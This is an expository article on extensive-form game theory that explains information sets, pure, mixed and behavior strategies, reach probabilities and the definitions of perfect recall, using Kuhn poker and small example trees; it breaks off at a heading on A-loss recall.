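# Perfect recall and information sets in extensive-form games: what treating indistinguishable histories identically requires

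## What are an information set and a strategy?

An extensive-form game is a mathematical model of a situation in which players act one after another, sometimes with chance events in between, and may know only part of what has already happened. Economists use the model to study signalling and competition between firms, and computer scientists have used it to build strong poker programs. Game theorists draw the game as a tree that starts at one point and branches at every move. To represent what players know, the model groups points of the tree into information sets. Each information set contains points that the player about to move cannot tell apart.

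In every extensive-form game, a player must act the same way throughout an information set, because they cannot follow a plan that depends on a difference they cannot see. Perfect recall is a separate restriction on which points may share a set, and not all games satisfy it. It requires, roughly, that players never forget what they have seen or done. Several central results about games fail without it.

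*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, extended a theory that von Neumann had first published in 1928. It described games using sets (Van Damme, 2018, *Extensive Form Games*). In 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn recast the description as a tree, which became the standard form. Kuhn also introduced perfect recall, and *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games* (Thompson, 1952), a RAND Corporation memorandum, credited him with the idea before his 1953 paper appeared.

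### Histories, payoffs and information sets

A history is the sequence of actions that the players and chance have taken since the start of the game. The empty sequence, written ∅, is the start itself. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define histories for single-player games, and the definition carries over to any number of players. They require that if a sequence belongs to the game, so does every shorter sequence it extends. A game that contains the history "bet, call" therefore also contains "bet" and ∅. This requirement makes the histories the nodes of a tree, so "history" and "node" mean the same thing. The branches leaving a node are the actions available there.

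So each node has exactly one path leading to it. In chess, two different orders of moves can produce the same board position, but each order is a different history and so a different node.

A terminal history is one that no action extends, so the game ends there. It gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how much that player values the ending. Payoffs are scaled so that a player facing uncertain endings prefers the option with the higher expected payoff. At every other history, either exactly one player moves or chance does. When chance moves, the rules fix the probability of each action.

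Kuhn poker, a small card game that Kuhn devised in 1950, has all of these parts. The deck has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot, and chance deals each of them one card, so there are six possible deals, each with probability 1/6. Player 1 then checks (stakes nothing more) or bets one more chip. After a bet, player 2 folds or calls. After a check, player 2 either checks, which ends the hand, or bets, and then player 1 must fold or call. The betting can go five ways for each of the six deals, which gives 30 terminal histories. A player who folds loses one chip. Otherwise, the player with the higher card wins one chip if both players checked, or two if one player called the other's bet.

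An extensive-form game divides the histories at which a given player moves into information sets, with each history in exactly one set. The player knows which set play has reached but not which history in it, though the player may think some histories likelier than others. All histories in a set must offer the same actions, because otherwise the player could tell some of them apart by looking at the available actions.

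Suppose player 1 holds the queen in Kuhn poker and is about to make the first move. Player 2 has either the jack or the king, and player 1 cannot see which, so the two corresponding histories form one information set. If player 1 checks and player 2 bets, player 1 reaches a second information set, again with two histories. Each player has six information sets in all, two for each card.

A game has perfect information when every information set contains a single history, so the player to move knows everything that has happened, as in chess. Perfect recall requires only that players remember what they have learned and done, so poker has it even though the opponent's cards are hidden.

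### One tree in two versions

Kuhn poker is too large to write out in full at every step, so we illustrate the basic points with a much smaller tree. It has one player and no chance moves. The player first chooses L or R, then l or r. There are seven histories: the start ∅, the two intermediate histories L and R, and the four endings Ll, Lr, Rl and Rr. We leave the payoffs unspecified for now because the definitions do not depend on them.

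In the remembering version, the player knows at the second move whether the first was L or R, so the information sets are {∅}, {L} and {R}, each containing one history.

In the forgetting version, the information sets are {∅} and {L, R}. At the second move, the player knows that it is the second move and that the options are l and r, but does not know whether the first choice was L or R. Piccione and Rubinstein use a tree of this kind as one of their three basic examples of imperfect recall.

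Both versions have the same tree, actions and endings, and differ only in that the forgetting version merges two information sets into one.

A "player" in this model need not be one person, and the mathematics is the same if it is not. This may make it seem less odd that a player could forget a choice made a moment ago. Thompson observed that a player might be a team whose members cannot agree on a common plan beforehand or communicate properly during play. The forgetting version then describes two partners with the same interests. The first picks L or R, and the second picks l or r, with no contact between them. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a similar interpretation, due to the mathematician John Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organization that sends instructions to many agents.

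### Pure strategies

A pure strategy assigns one action to each of a player's information sets. Von Neumann and Morgenstern already had the essential idea that a strategy is a set of rules that tells a participant "how to behave in every possible situation of the game". Because a pure strategy assigns actions to information sets rather than to single histories, it prescribes the same action at indistinguishable histories by definition.

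A player's number of pure strategies is the product of the numbers of actions at that player's information sets. The remembering version has three information sets with two actions each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pure strategies. The forgetting version has two such sets, which gives 2 × 2 = 4.

The table lists all twelve strategies, sorted by the ending each one leads to. For the remembering version, the capital letter is the first move, and the two small letters are the actions planned after L and after R, in that order. So L-lr means "choose L; after L choose l; after R choose r". Strategies for the forgetting version have only one small letter because they include only one plan for the second move.

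| Ending | Remembering version | Forgetting version |
|---|---|---|
| Ll | L-ll, L-lr | L-l |
| Lr | L-rl, L-rr | L-r |
| Rl | R-ll, R-rl | R-l |
| Rr | R-lr, R-rr | R-r |

In the remembering version, two strategies lead to each ending. L-ll and L-lr, for example, differ only in what the player would do after R, and a player who follows either of them never gets to R. A full strategy includes such instructions anyway. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes them by putting a blank at each information set that the strategy's own earlier choices rule out, which gives the strategy's reduced form. In reduced form, the remembering version also has four pure strategies, one for each ending. A player who does not randomize can therefore bring about any of the four endings in either version, so forgetting does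 not limit that player.

The number of pure strategies a player has grows exponentially with the number of information sets. In Kuhn poker, which is played with only three cards, each player has six information sets with two actions at each, and therefore 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, notes that this growth makes a table of all strategies impractical for large games.

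### Two ways to randomize

Players often do better by being unpredictable. If a player bets only with the king, opponents soon stop calling. The model lets a player randomize in two ways, which differ in when the player makes the random choice.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one pure strategy before the game begins and follows it to the end. In the forgetting version, for example, a player might toss a coin beforehand and play L-l on heads and R-r on tails.

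A behavior strategy instead assigns a probability distribution over actions to each information set. The player makes a new draw, independent of all the earlier ones, each time play arrives at one of those sets. Here too the player must use the same distribution at every history in the set. A behavior strategy in the remembering version consists of three numbers:

- $p$, the probability of L at the first move;
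- $q_L$, the probability of l after L;
- $q_R$, the probability of l after R.

In the forgetting version there are two, $p$ and a single $q$, the probability of l at the second move.

A pure strategy is a special case of both mixed and behavior strategies, with all the probability on one choice. Behavior strategies are much shorter to write down. In Kuhn poker, a mixed strategy needs a probability for each of 64 pure strategies, while a behavior strategy needs only six, one for each of the player's information sets. Thompson gave this as a reason to study them, since a number of games were considerably easier to solve using behavior strategies first. Whether a player loses anything by using only behavior strategies depends on perfect recall.

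### Reach probability

Once every player has a strategy, each history has a probability of occurring, called its reach probability. This is the product of the probabilities of all the actions along the path from the start to that history.

In Kuhn poker, chance deals the queen to player 1 and the jack to player 2 with probability 1/6. Suppose player 1 checks a queen with probability 0.9, and player 2 bets a jack after a check with probability 1/3. The history consisting of this deal, a check and a bet then has reach probability 1/6 × 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.05.

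Each factor in the product comes from one source: 1/6 from chance, 0.9 from player 1 and 1/3 from player 2. On a longer path a player may have acted several times, and one can then collect all of that player's factors together. For a history $h$ in a game with two players this gives

$$\pi(h) = \pi_1(h)\cdot\pi_2(h)\cdot\pi_c(h),$$

where $\pi_1(h)$ and $\pi_2(h)$ are the players' parts and $\pi_c(h)$ is the part due to chance. With more players there are more factors. If player 1 changes strategy, only $\pi_1$ changes. That makes it possible to study one player's choices while holding everyone else's fixed.

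Under a behavior strategy, a player's part is the product of the probabilities the player assigns to their own actions on the path. Under a mixed strategy, it is the total weight on the pure strategies that would take all of those actions. For example, in the remembering version, the player's part for the ending Ll is the weight on L-ll plus the weight on L-lr.

A player's part is not in general a probability distribution over endings. If player 1 in Kuhn poker always bets, player 1's part equals 1 at each of the 12 endings that begin with a bet, because player 1's only action before those endings is the bet, which has probability 1. These 12 parts add up to 12. The total over all endings is 1 only after the part at each ending is multiplied by the parts due to player 2 and to chance.

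In the small tree there is just one player and no chance, so the player's part is the whole reach probability. Under a behavior strategy, the four endings have these probabilities:

| Ending | Remembering version | Forgetting version |
|---|---|---|
| Ll | $p\,q_L$ | $p\,q$ |
| Lr | $p\,(1-q_L)$ | $p\,(1-q)$ |
| Rl | $(1-p)\,q_R$ | $(1-p)\,q$ |
| Rr | $(1-p)(1-q_R)$ | $(1-p)(1-q)$ |

With $p = 0.6$, $q_L = 0.5$ and $q_R = 0.2$, the remembering player reaches Ll and Lr with probability 0.3 each, Rl with probability 0.08 and Rr with probability 0.32. The forgetting player must use the same probability $q$ after L and after R. With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, this player still reaches Ll and Lr with probability 0.3 each, but reaches Rl and Rr with probability 0.2 each. Lowering $q$ to 0.2 raises the probability of Rr to 0.32, but it also lowers the probability of Ll from 0.3 to 0.12.

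## What does playing the same way at indistinguishable histories require?

The player in the forgetting version must use one probability $q$ after both L and R because those two histories share an information set. Two rules are at work here. If $h$ and $h'$ are histories in the same information set, then

$$A(h) = A(h') \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma(h) = \sigma(h').$$

Here $A(h)$ is the set of actions available at $h$, and $\sigma(h)$ is the action, or probability distribution over actions, that the player's strategy prescribes there.

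Both rules hold in every extensive-form game, whether or not the players remember everything. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) studies how a learning algorithm performs when players forget, and imposes both rules on all the games it considers. It defines perfect recall separately, and only some of those games satisfy that definition.

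### The same actions must be available

Carminati and colleagues base the first rule on the assumption that players know which actions they can take whenever it is their turn. If the forgetting version offered a third action after R but not after L, the player could infer the first move from the available actions.

Histories in the same information set must have the same available actions. In Kuhn poker, this means that a history where player 1 has checked can't share an information set with one where player 1 has bet, because player 2 may check or bet after a check, and fold or call after a bet. Even a player 2 who had paid no attention to player 1's move could work it out from these options.

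Battigalli and Generoso (2022), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, derive the rule from a more basic description of play. In their model, players receive messages as the game goes on, such as "your opponent moved, now you can choose a or b", and each message determines which actions its recipient can take next. Two histories that produce the same message therefore offer the same actions. The rule applies equally to players who forget, because they need only the latest message to know their options.

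The converse does not hold, since histories with the same actions can be in different information sets. In the version where the player remembers, l and r are available after both L and R, but the player knows which one occurred. The rule also requires programmers who shrink a poker game by removing actions to remove an action from every history in an information set or from none of them.

### One prescription for each information set

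A pure strategy can be written as a function that assigns an action to each node, instead of one to each information set. Halpern and Pass (2022) use this form in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* and require nodes in the same information set to have the same action.

In the forgetting version, the player moves at three nodes, ∅, L and R, and has two actions at each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions from nodes to actions. Four of these prescribe the same second move after L as after R, and they are the pure strategies L-l, L-r, R-l and R-r. The condition excludes the other four, which prescribe different second moves. One of them is "choose L; after L choose l; after R choose r", which is the strategy L-lr in the remembering version. For behavior strategies, the condition is $q_L = q_R$.

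A player who remembers can also set $q_L = q_R$, since players who can tell two histories apart may still treat them alike, and often have no reason not to. So merging two information sets only removes behavior strategies, and splitting one only adds them.

The rule constrains each plan a player might follow, not the pattern an observer would see over many plays under a mixed strategy. If the forgetting player tosses a coin beforehand and plays L-l on heads and R-r on tails, an observer of a hundred plays would see l after every L and r after every R. The coin toss determines both moves, which makes the player appear to respond to the first move. The player cannot do so, and neither L-l nor R-r treats the two histories differently. Under a behavior strategy, the player draws independently from the same distribution after either first move, so the observer would see l at about the same rate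 after L as after R.

### Which actions count as the same

The rule $\sigma(h) = \sigma(h')$ assumes that the same action can be taken at different histories. But l leads to the ending Ll after L and to Rl after R. These two moves count as one action only because whoever wrote down the game gave them the same name.

The names of the moves matter. Suppose we rename the second moves in the forgetting version "match" and "switch". The tree, the endings and the information sets stay the same.

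| Second move | Leads to, after L | Leads to, after R |
|---|---|---|
| l (old name) | Ll | Rl |
| r (old name) | Lr | Rr |
| match (new name) | Ll | Rr |
| switch (new name) | Lr | Rl |

Under the old names, a behavior strategy that plays L with probability $p$ and l with probability $q$ produces a matching ending, Ll or Rr, with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. If the player chooses L half the time, this equals 1/2 for every $q$. The only behavior strategies that always match are L-l and R-r, which do not randomize. Under the new names, the player can choose L with any probability and then play "match", which always produces a matching ending even though the player still doesn't know which first move they made.

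In the version where the player remembers, the same renaming does not change which probabilities the player can give to the four endings. The player chooses separately after L and after R, so "match" after R is another name for r.

The right way to name actions depends on what the player can physically do. A player who faces a machine with two levers, l and r, and has forgotten which one they pulled first can decide to pull l, but cannot decide to pull "the same lever as last time". If the machine also has a button that repeats the first choice, the player can match that choice without remembering it. The modeler has to find out which machine the player faces, because giving two actions the same name means claiming that the player can take whichever one is available by doing the same thing, without knowing where they are in the game.

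The same point applies to games in which nobody forgets anything. The textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information* introduces information sets with a game in which two people each choose between two events, B and S. If both choose B, player 1 earns 2 and player 2 earns 1. If both choose S, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both earn 0. Player 2 moves second without seeing player 1's choice, so both of player 2's nodes in the tree have the same labels, B and S.

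Suppose we replace player 2's options with "go where player 1 went" and "go to the other event". Player 2 would always follow, since that earns at least 1 and the alternative earns 0, so player 1 could choose B and be sure of getting 2. In the original game, player 1 can't be sure of this because player 2 might go to S. Each player moves only once and so has nothing to forget, but the new labels make a hard coordination problem easy.

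### What the rules do not require

A player must act the same way at every history in an information set, but the histories need not be alike in other ways. Kuhn poker is an example.

Suppose player 1 holds the queen, has checked, and now faces a bet from player 2, who holds either the jack or the king. Calling gives player 1 +2 against the jack and −2 against the king, while folding gives −1 in both cases. Player 1 should therefore call against the jack and fold against the king. The definition of an information set allows payoffs and best actions to differ in this way between histories in the same set.

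The game can also continue differently after different histories in the same information set. If player 1 checks the queen at the start of the hand, play moves to one of two information sets of player 2, depending on player 2's card, and player 2 may well bet with one card and check with the other. The rule about available actions covers only the player's next move. Lanctot and colleagues introduce a class of games in which payoffs and continuations must correspond across a merged set, but they need these extra conditions for a theorem about learning. Ordinary information sets do not have to meet them.

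The histories in a set also need not be equally likely, and the player may have definite beliefs about which one has occurred. Piccione and Rubinstein include this in their basic description of the model: a player who cannot distinguish the points in a set can still make inferences about them. If play can pass through an information set $I$ at most once, and reaches it with positive probability, then Bayes' rule gives the probability of being at history $h$ as

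$$\mu(h \mid I) = \frac{\pi(h)}{\sum_{h' \in I} \pi(h')},$$

which is the reach probability of $h$ divided by the total for the set.

Suppose, as before, that player 1 checks a queen with probability 0.9 and that player 2 bets a jack after a check with probability 1/3. Suppose also that player 2 always bets the king. The history with the jack then has reach probability 1/6 × 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.05, and the history with the king has reach probability 1/6 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.15. The total is 0.2, so player 1 should believe that player 2 has the jack with probability 1/4 and the king with probability 3/4. The factor 0.9 appears in both products and cancels, so these probabilities depend only on how player 2 plays.

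Calling therefore earns, on average,

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac34 \cdot (-2) = -1,$$

which is exactly what folding earns. This is no coincidence. Player 2's betting here is part of an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. If player 2 bet the jack more than a third of the time, calling would earn more than −1, and player 1 should always call with the queen. If player 2 bet the jack less often, player 1 should always fold. At one third, player 1 is indifferent, and is therefore willing to randomize.

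In one of the equilibria that Kuhn found, player 1 always checks at first and then calls a bet with the queen one time in three. That frequency in turn makes player 2 indifferent between checking and betting with the jack. Checking loses one chip for certain. If player 2 bets, the result depends on whether player 1 holds the queen or the king, which are equally likely. Against the queen, player 2 loses 2 a third of the time and wins 1 otherwise, which averages 0. Against the king, player 2 always loses 2. Betting therefore averages −1, the same as checking.

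The rule requires player 1 to call with probability 1/3 against both the jack and the king. Player 1 may still call on one hand and fold on the next, because the two hands involve separate draws from the same distribution. Calling only against the jack would raise player 1's average result at this information set from −1 to $\tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac34 \cdot (-1) = -\tfrac14$, but that plan is not a strategy in Kuhn poker because it treats two histories in one information set differently. Player 1 has to choose an action that is best on average, given their beliefs about player 2's card.

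An information set describes which histories one player cannot tell apart when it is their turn to move. Player 2 can see their own card, and so can tell apart the two histories that confuse player 1. The standard model does not describe what players know while they wait for their turn, or after the game has ended. Battigalli and Generoso add this information by letting players receive messages when they have no move to make. They point out that some theories need it, such as those in which people care about what they believe at the end of the game.

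### What a player knows and what a plan can do

So far an information set has meant a limit on what a player knows. It can also mean a limit on plans. In that sense, it is a group of histories for which a plan can contain only one instruction, whether or not the player can tell them apart.

Isbell's interpretation of the player as an organization that instructs many agents fits the second reading well. Piccione and Rubinstein mention two reasons why one instruction might cover several situations. The agents may be unable to tell one another what has happened, which is a limit on knowledge, or the organization may need to keep its instructions simple. For example, an insurance company might tell every clerk to reject claims without a receipt. This plan treats an honest and a dishonest customer identically, even if the clerk can tell them apart.

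The two readings lead to the same result for a player who chooses a strategy before the game and sticks to it, because the available strategies and their payoffs are the same under both. The results can differ when a player reconsiders partway through. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with a single-player game from Piccione and Rubinstein that they call "match nature".

Chance first goes left or right, each with probability 1/2, and the player sees which. The player can then stop and earn 2, or continue. A player who continues forgets what chance did and must guess which way it went. If chance went left, a correct guess earns 3 and a wrong one loses 6. If chance went right, a correct guess earns 4 and a wrong one loses 2. Here are four plans and their payoffs.

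| Plan | Chance went left | Chance went right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop after left; after right, continue and guess "right" | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| After left, continue and guess "left"; stop after right | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Always continue and guess correctly | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

The last plan is not a strategy, because the two guesses take place in the same information set. The best actual strategy averages 3.

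Suppose a player adopts this best strategy and then sees chance go left. The strategy prescribes stopping, for a payoff of 2, but continuing and guessing "left" would give 3. A player who can change plans at this point and remember the new plan will do so. If chance goes right, the same player will keep the original plan and guess "right". The player therefore gets 3 after left and 4 after right, the payoffs of the plan that the rules of the game exclude.

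This is possible because the player remembers which plan they are following. A player who knows their plan is to guess "left" can infer that chance went left, even with no memory of seeing it. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, drew the general conclusion in *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997). As Halpern and Pass report it, information sets poorly describe what players know if the players always know their current strategy and can change it.

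One response is to keep interpreting information sets in terms of knowledge but describe more carefully what players know. Halpern proposed a richer model in which one can state explicitly what a player knows about the strategy in use. The other response is to treat the information set as a restriction on plans and rule out any change that would violate it. Halpern and Pass do this in their main definition of rational play in games with forgetting. Their players commit to a strategy before the game begins and compare it only with alternatives that prescribe the same thing throughout each information set. The second response is simpler, and most of the mathematics in this field assumes something like it, but it doesn't explain why the player who sees chance go left should not reconsider.

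The rule is useful only if players also have some knowledge of their own strategy. Halpern and Pass change the game's payoffs so that a correct guess always earns 3 and a wrong one always loses 6. The left and right sides of the game are then symmetric, so two strategies are equally good. A player can stop after left and, after right, continue and guess "right", or do the reverse. Each strategy averages 2.5. A player who has forgotten which one they adopted cannot recover it by working out the best strategy again, since there are two. Guessing at random would earn −1.5 on average. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent player might always stop, for a sure 2.

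### Notes, orders and reminders

If the player in the forgetting version wrote "L" or "R" on paper after the first move and looked at it before the second, the game would in effect become the remembering version. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore assume that the player cannot use any external device to keep track of what they would otherwise forget. They note that in practice people can influence what they remember, and that the assumption avoids the question of how much memory is worth acquiring. The theory can still handle notes by treating a game with a notepad as a different game, with extra actions for writing and finer information sets for the player who reads.

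Theorists disagree about whether a player who forgets information can still remember a new plan. Battigalli proposed in 1997 that players who reconsider should not be able to change what they will do at a later information set that their original plan would also have reached. In effect, they will not remember the change when they get there. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to several responses to their first paper, agree that this suits a team whose members have trouble communicating. But they argue that people who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on orders. For example, an officer in the field who can see the enemy but cannot describe its position to the artillery may still be able to send a message about whether to open fire. Similarly, a person may be unable to memorize a detailed report but still remember the conclusion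 they drew from it.

The example describes people convincingly, but it is less clear that it counts against the rule. An order that depends on the enemy's position carries information about that position. If the tree shows the artillery officer receiving the order, then "fire" and "hold" lead to different information sets, and the officer can act differently in each without breaking the rule. The problem arises only when the tree omits the order. Much of the disagreement is then about whether a given tree fully describes the situation, which cannot be determined from the tree itself. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the conventional model leaves several such questions open, including whether a player can revise a strategy during play and, where play can return to the same information set, whether a revision also covers later visits. These questions make no difference to optimal behavior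 in single-player problems with perfect recall, which is why theorists could ignore them for so long.

Battigalli and Generoso trace the difficulty to information sets, which combine the information players receive under the rules of the game with how much of it they retain. The forgetting version therefore fits both a forgetful person and two partners who cannot communicate. Piccione and Rubinstein add a third possibility, which involves neither forgetting nor a lack of contact. A driver might clearly remember every intersection passed so far and still fail to work out that the next one is the seventeenth.

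Battigalli and Generoso propose describing the rules and the players' memories separately, then deriving the information sets from the two together. They prove that every division of histories into information sets, including those of forgetful players, arises from some such combination. They also show that information sets cannot represent some failures of memory. A player might be certain of something that did not happen. Or a player might confuse one history with a second, and the second with a third, but still tell the first from the third. Information sets cannot represent this because each history belongs to exactly one set, and any two histories in a set are indistinguishable from each other.

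Battigalli and Generoso also criticize Kuhn's 1953 description of perfect recall as a condition under which the rules of the game allow players to remember everything they knew and chose at earlier moves. They object that it is unclear how rules could stop players from remembering, since memory belongs to the player.

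## What does perfect recall add?

Kuhn explained perfect recall in terms of memory, but the condition itself refers only to the tree and its information sets. It uses a player's own sequence, which is the ordered list of the information sets that the player has visited, and the actions they took there, on the way to a history. The list leaves out the information set where the player is about to move. If $X_i(h)$ stands for player $i$'s own sequence at history $h$, then player $i$ has perfect recall when

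$$X_i(h) = X_i(h') \quad\text{for any two histories } h, h' \text{ in the same information set of player } i.$$

A game has perfect recall when all of its players do. If two histories look the same to a player, the player must have faced the same information sets earlier in both and made the same choices at them. Otherwise, a player who remembered the past could tell the two histories apart.

### How to test a game

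We can test a game for perfect recall by taking each history where a player moves, writing that player's own sequence next to it, and comparing the entries within each information set. Here is the test for the small tree.

| History | Own sequence | Remembering version | Forgetting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | empty | {∅} | {∅} |
| L | at {∅}, chose L | {L} | {L, R} |
| R | at {∅}, chose R | {R} | {L, R} |

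The remembering version has perfect recall because each of its information sets contains only one history, so there is no second history to compare it with. Every game with perfect information has perfect recall for the same reason. The forgetting version does not have it because {L, R} contains two histories with different own sequences.

Kuhn poker has larger information sets but still satisfies perfect recall. When player 1 has checked with the queen and faces a bet, player 2 may hold the jack or the king, but in both cases player 1's own sequence is holding the queen and then checking. Player 2 moves only once in any hand, so player 2's own sequence before that move is always empty.

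To check that the sequences agree, it is enough to compare their last entries. Suppose that in every information set, either all histories have the same last entry or none has any entries. Histories with the same last entry passed through the same earlier information set, where their last entries also agree. Repeating this step back to the start shows that the whole sequences agree.

Own sequences list information sets as well as actions because actions alone can miss a difference. In "match nature", the player forgets which way chance went before guessing it. The only action before the guess is "continue", so a list of actions would be identical at both histories. The earlier information sets differ, because the player saw "left" in one case and "right" in the other, so the game lacks perfect recall. *Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) gives actions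 at different information sets different names, so it can compare actions only.

The test covers only what players knew when it was their turn. Suppose a player glimpses a card, waits while an opponent moves, and forgets the card before their own first move. The histories for the different cards then share an information set, but the player's own sequence is empty at all of them, so the player satisfies the definition of perfect recall. The same tree would describe a player who never saw the card.

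### Equivalent definitions

Kuhn defined perfect recall using pure strategies. A history is possible under a player's strategy if some moves by chance and the other players lead to it when the player follows that strategy. Kuhn required that if one history in an information set is possible under a strategy, all the others are too. In the forgetting version, L is possible under the strategy L-l but R is not, so the condition fails. In Kuhn poker, both histories in the example above are possible under a strategy that checks the queen, and neither is possible under one that bets it.

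A player's strategy makes a history possible exactly when it takes every action in the player's own sequence leading to that history. In *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2017) proved that Kuhn's definition and three later ones are equivalent, even in games that never end or that offer infinitely many actions. One of the three, by Andrés Perea, ignores the order of the player's past choices. Order can be ignored when checking the whole game because, if a player could reach one information set by the same choices in two different orders, some earlier set would already violate the definition.

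Economist Klaus Ritzberger took a different approach and split perfect recall into simpler parts. In *Recall in extensive form games* (1999), Ritzberger showed that it amounts to three independent requirements, which Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, express in terms of information sets:

- Players do not forget what they did. Their memory of their own past choices could not split any of their information sets. The forgetting version fails here.
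- Players do not forget what they knew. An ending that was impossible at one information set stays impossible at the player's later ones. Match nature fails here, because a player who sees chance go left can rule out every ending on the right, but at the guess those endings are possible again.
- A player's information sets come in a consistent order. Say that set $A$ comes before set $B$ if some play of the game visits $A$ and later $B$. Then no set may come before itself, and if $A$ comes before $B$ and $B$ before $C$, then $A$ must come before $C$.

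Kuhn's explanation mentions only knowledge and choices, not the requirement about order. Ritzberger argued in *Perfect Recall* (1997) that this requirement does not follow from rationality, whereas the rest of perfect recall arguably does once the information sets are ordered. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger later wrote that a game without perfect recall does not properly capture rational behavior, but the 1997 argument supports that claim only for games whose information sets are ordered.

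Battigalli and Generoso objected to Kuhn's idea that rules can allow players to remember, and they offer a replacement for it. They prove that information sets satisfy perfect recall exactly when they could arise from some rules about which messages players receive, if the players remember every message and all their own actions. On this account, perfect recall means that players with perfect memories could face these information sets, whether or not the actual players have good memories.

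Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger also found a new characterization that treats each choice as the set of endings still possible after the player makes it. A player has perfect recall exactly when any two of their choices either have no endings in common or one contains all the endings of the other. In the remembering version, L is {Ll, Lr}, and choosing l after L is {Ll}, which lies inside it. In the forgetting version, L is still {Ll, Lr}, but l is {Ll, Rl}. These two sets share Ll and neither contains the other, so the player lacks perfect recall.

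Applying the same test to information sets instead of choices would not always detect forgetting. In the forgetting version, all four endings are possible at both {∅} and {L, R}, so the two information sets pass even though the player forgets.

### What perfect recall does not require

Players can have perfect recall without seeing what others do, which is why poker has it despite the hidden cards. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes imperfect information, where a player may never have observed another's move, from imperfect recall, where a player has lost information they once held.

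Perfect recall also does not guarantee that players could play the game while watching a clock. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015) gives an example in which a coin toss decides which of two players moves first. Each player in turn guesses whether they were first, and earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Each player has one information set, which contains both histories where they move first and histories where they move second. Neither player moves twice, so all own sequences are empty and the game has perfect recall. Each player should be right half the time.

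Suppose two people play this game in a room with a clock. If the organizer asks the first player at one o'clock and the second at two o'clock, both will know whether they are moving first or second. To hide this, the organizer would have to ask each player at a time that doesn't depend on that player's position. But player 1's time must be earlier than player 2's if the coin lands one way and later if it lands the other way, so no fixed schedule works. Randomizing the schedule does not fully solve the problem either. If players are to learn nothing from the clock, each player's times must have the same distribution, and therefore the same average, in both positions. But player 1's average would have to be earlier than player 2's for one coin result and later for the other.

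The organizer could instead let both players guess at the same time, since neither learns anything from the other. Jakobsen and colleagues rule this out with a variant in which the second player guesses only if the first guessed correctly.

An approximate solution does exist. The organizer picks a whole number $i$ at random from 1 to $N-1$ and asks the first player at time $i$ and the second at time $i+1$. A player asked at time 1 knows they are first, and one asked at time $N$ knows they are second. A player asked at any other time learns nothing about the order. The probability that neither player learns the order is $(N-3)/(N-1)$, which is 98% when $N$ is 101. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that every game has approximate schedules of this kind, but for some games the time needed grows as a tower of exponents whose height is proportional to the number of players, so those schedules are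 impossible to run in practice.

If we draw an arrow from each information set to every set that can follow it, the game has an exact schedule if and only if the arrows form no loop. The guessing game has perfect recall but no exact schedule, because one arrow leads from player 1's set to player 2's and another leads back. The forgetting version lacks perfect recall but has no loop, since {L, R} only ever follows {∅}, so it has an exact schedule and neither property implies the other.

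Carminati and colleagues use "timeable" in a narrower sense. They require all histories in an information set to have the same length, so that players always know how many actions have occurred. Suppose a coin toss decides whether player 1 moves before player 2 or not at all, and player 2 cannot tell which happened. An organizer can ask player 2 to move at two o'clock in either case, so the game has an exact schedule, but the histories in player 2's information set differ in length. Adding a dummy move to the shorter path would make the lengths equal.

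Jakobsen and colleagues describe perfect recall as a similar restriction, since it is hard to make people forget on command. It is easier to make computers forget. For example, researchers comparing two poker programs can wipe both programs' memories and replay the same hands with the roles reversed, which reduces the influence of luck.

### Four ways to fail

A player can fail the test by forgetting an action, an observation, the order of events, or whether they have been in the same situation before. The player forgets an action in the forgetting version and an observation in match nature. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan call forgetting an observation "signal loss" in an earlier paper, *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020).

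We can make the order of events uncertain in the guessing game by letting one person answer for both players and tossing a coin to decide whether question A or question B comes first. Each question has its own information set, and the person doesn't know at either one whether the other question has already come up. The game had perfect recall with two players but doesn't with one, because the person's own sequence at A is empty if A comes first and contains an answer to B if A comes second. Ritzberger's ordering condition also fails. Set A comes before set B in some plays and after it in others, so the condition would require A to come before itself, but no play visits A twice. Schlegel and Sun mention the practical case of people who send transactions to a blockchain without knowing in what order the network will process them.

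Absentmindedness is a failure of perfect recall in which a single play can visit the same information set twice. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver passes two intersections that look the same and can exit or continue at each. The driver has taken no action before the first intersection and has chosen "continue" before the second, but both lie in one information set, which therefore comes before itself. Absentmindedness can make choosing at random better than any pure strategy.

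Kuhn and Selten both excluded absentmindedness in their definitions of a game. It also cannot occur in the framework of Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, because two alternatives at one information set must lead to sets of endings that do not overlap. An absentminded driver who continues at the first intersection and exits at the second has used both alternatives, so the resulting ending would belong to both sets.

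### A-loss recall

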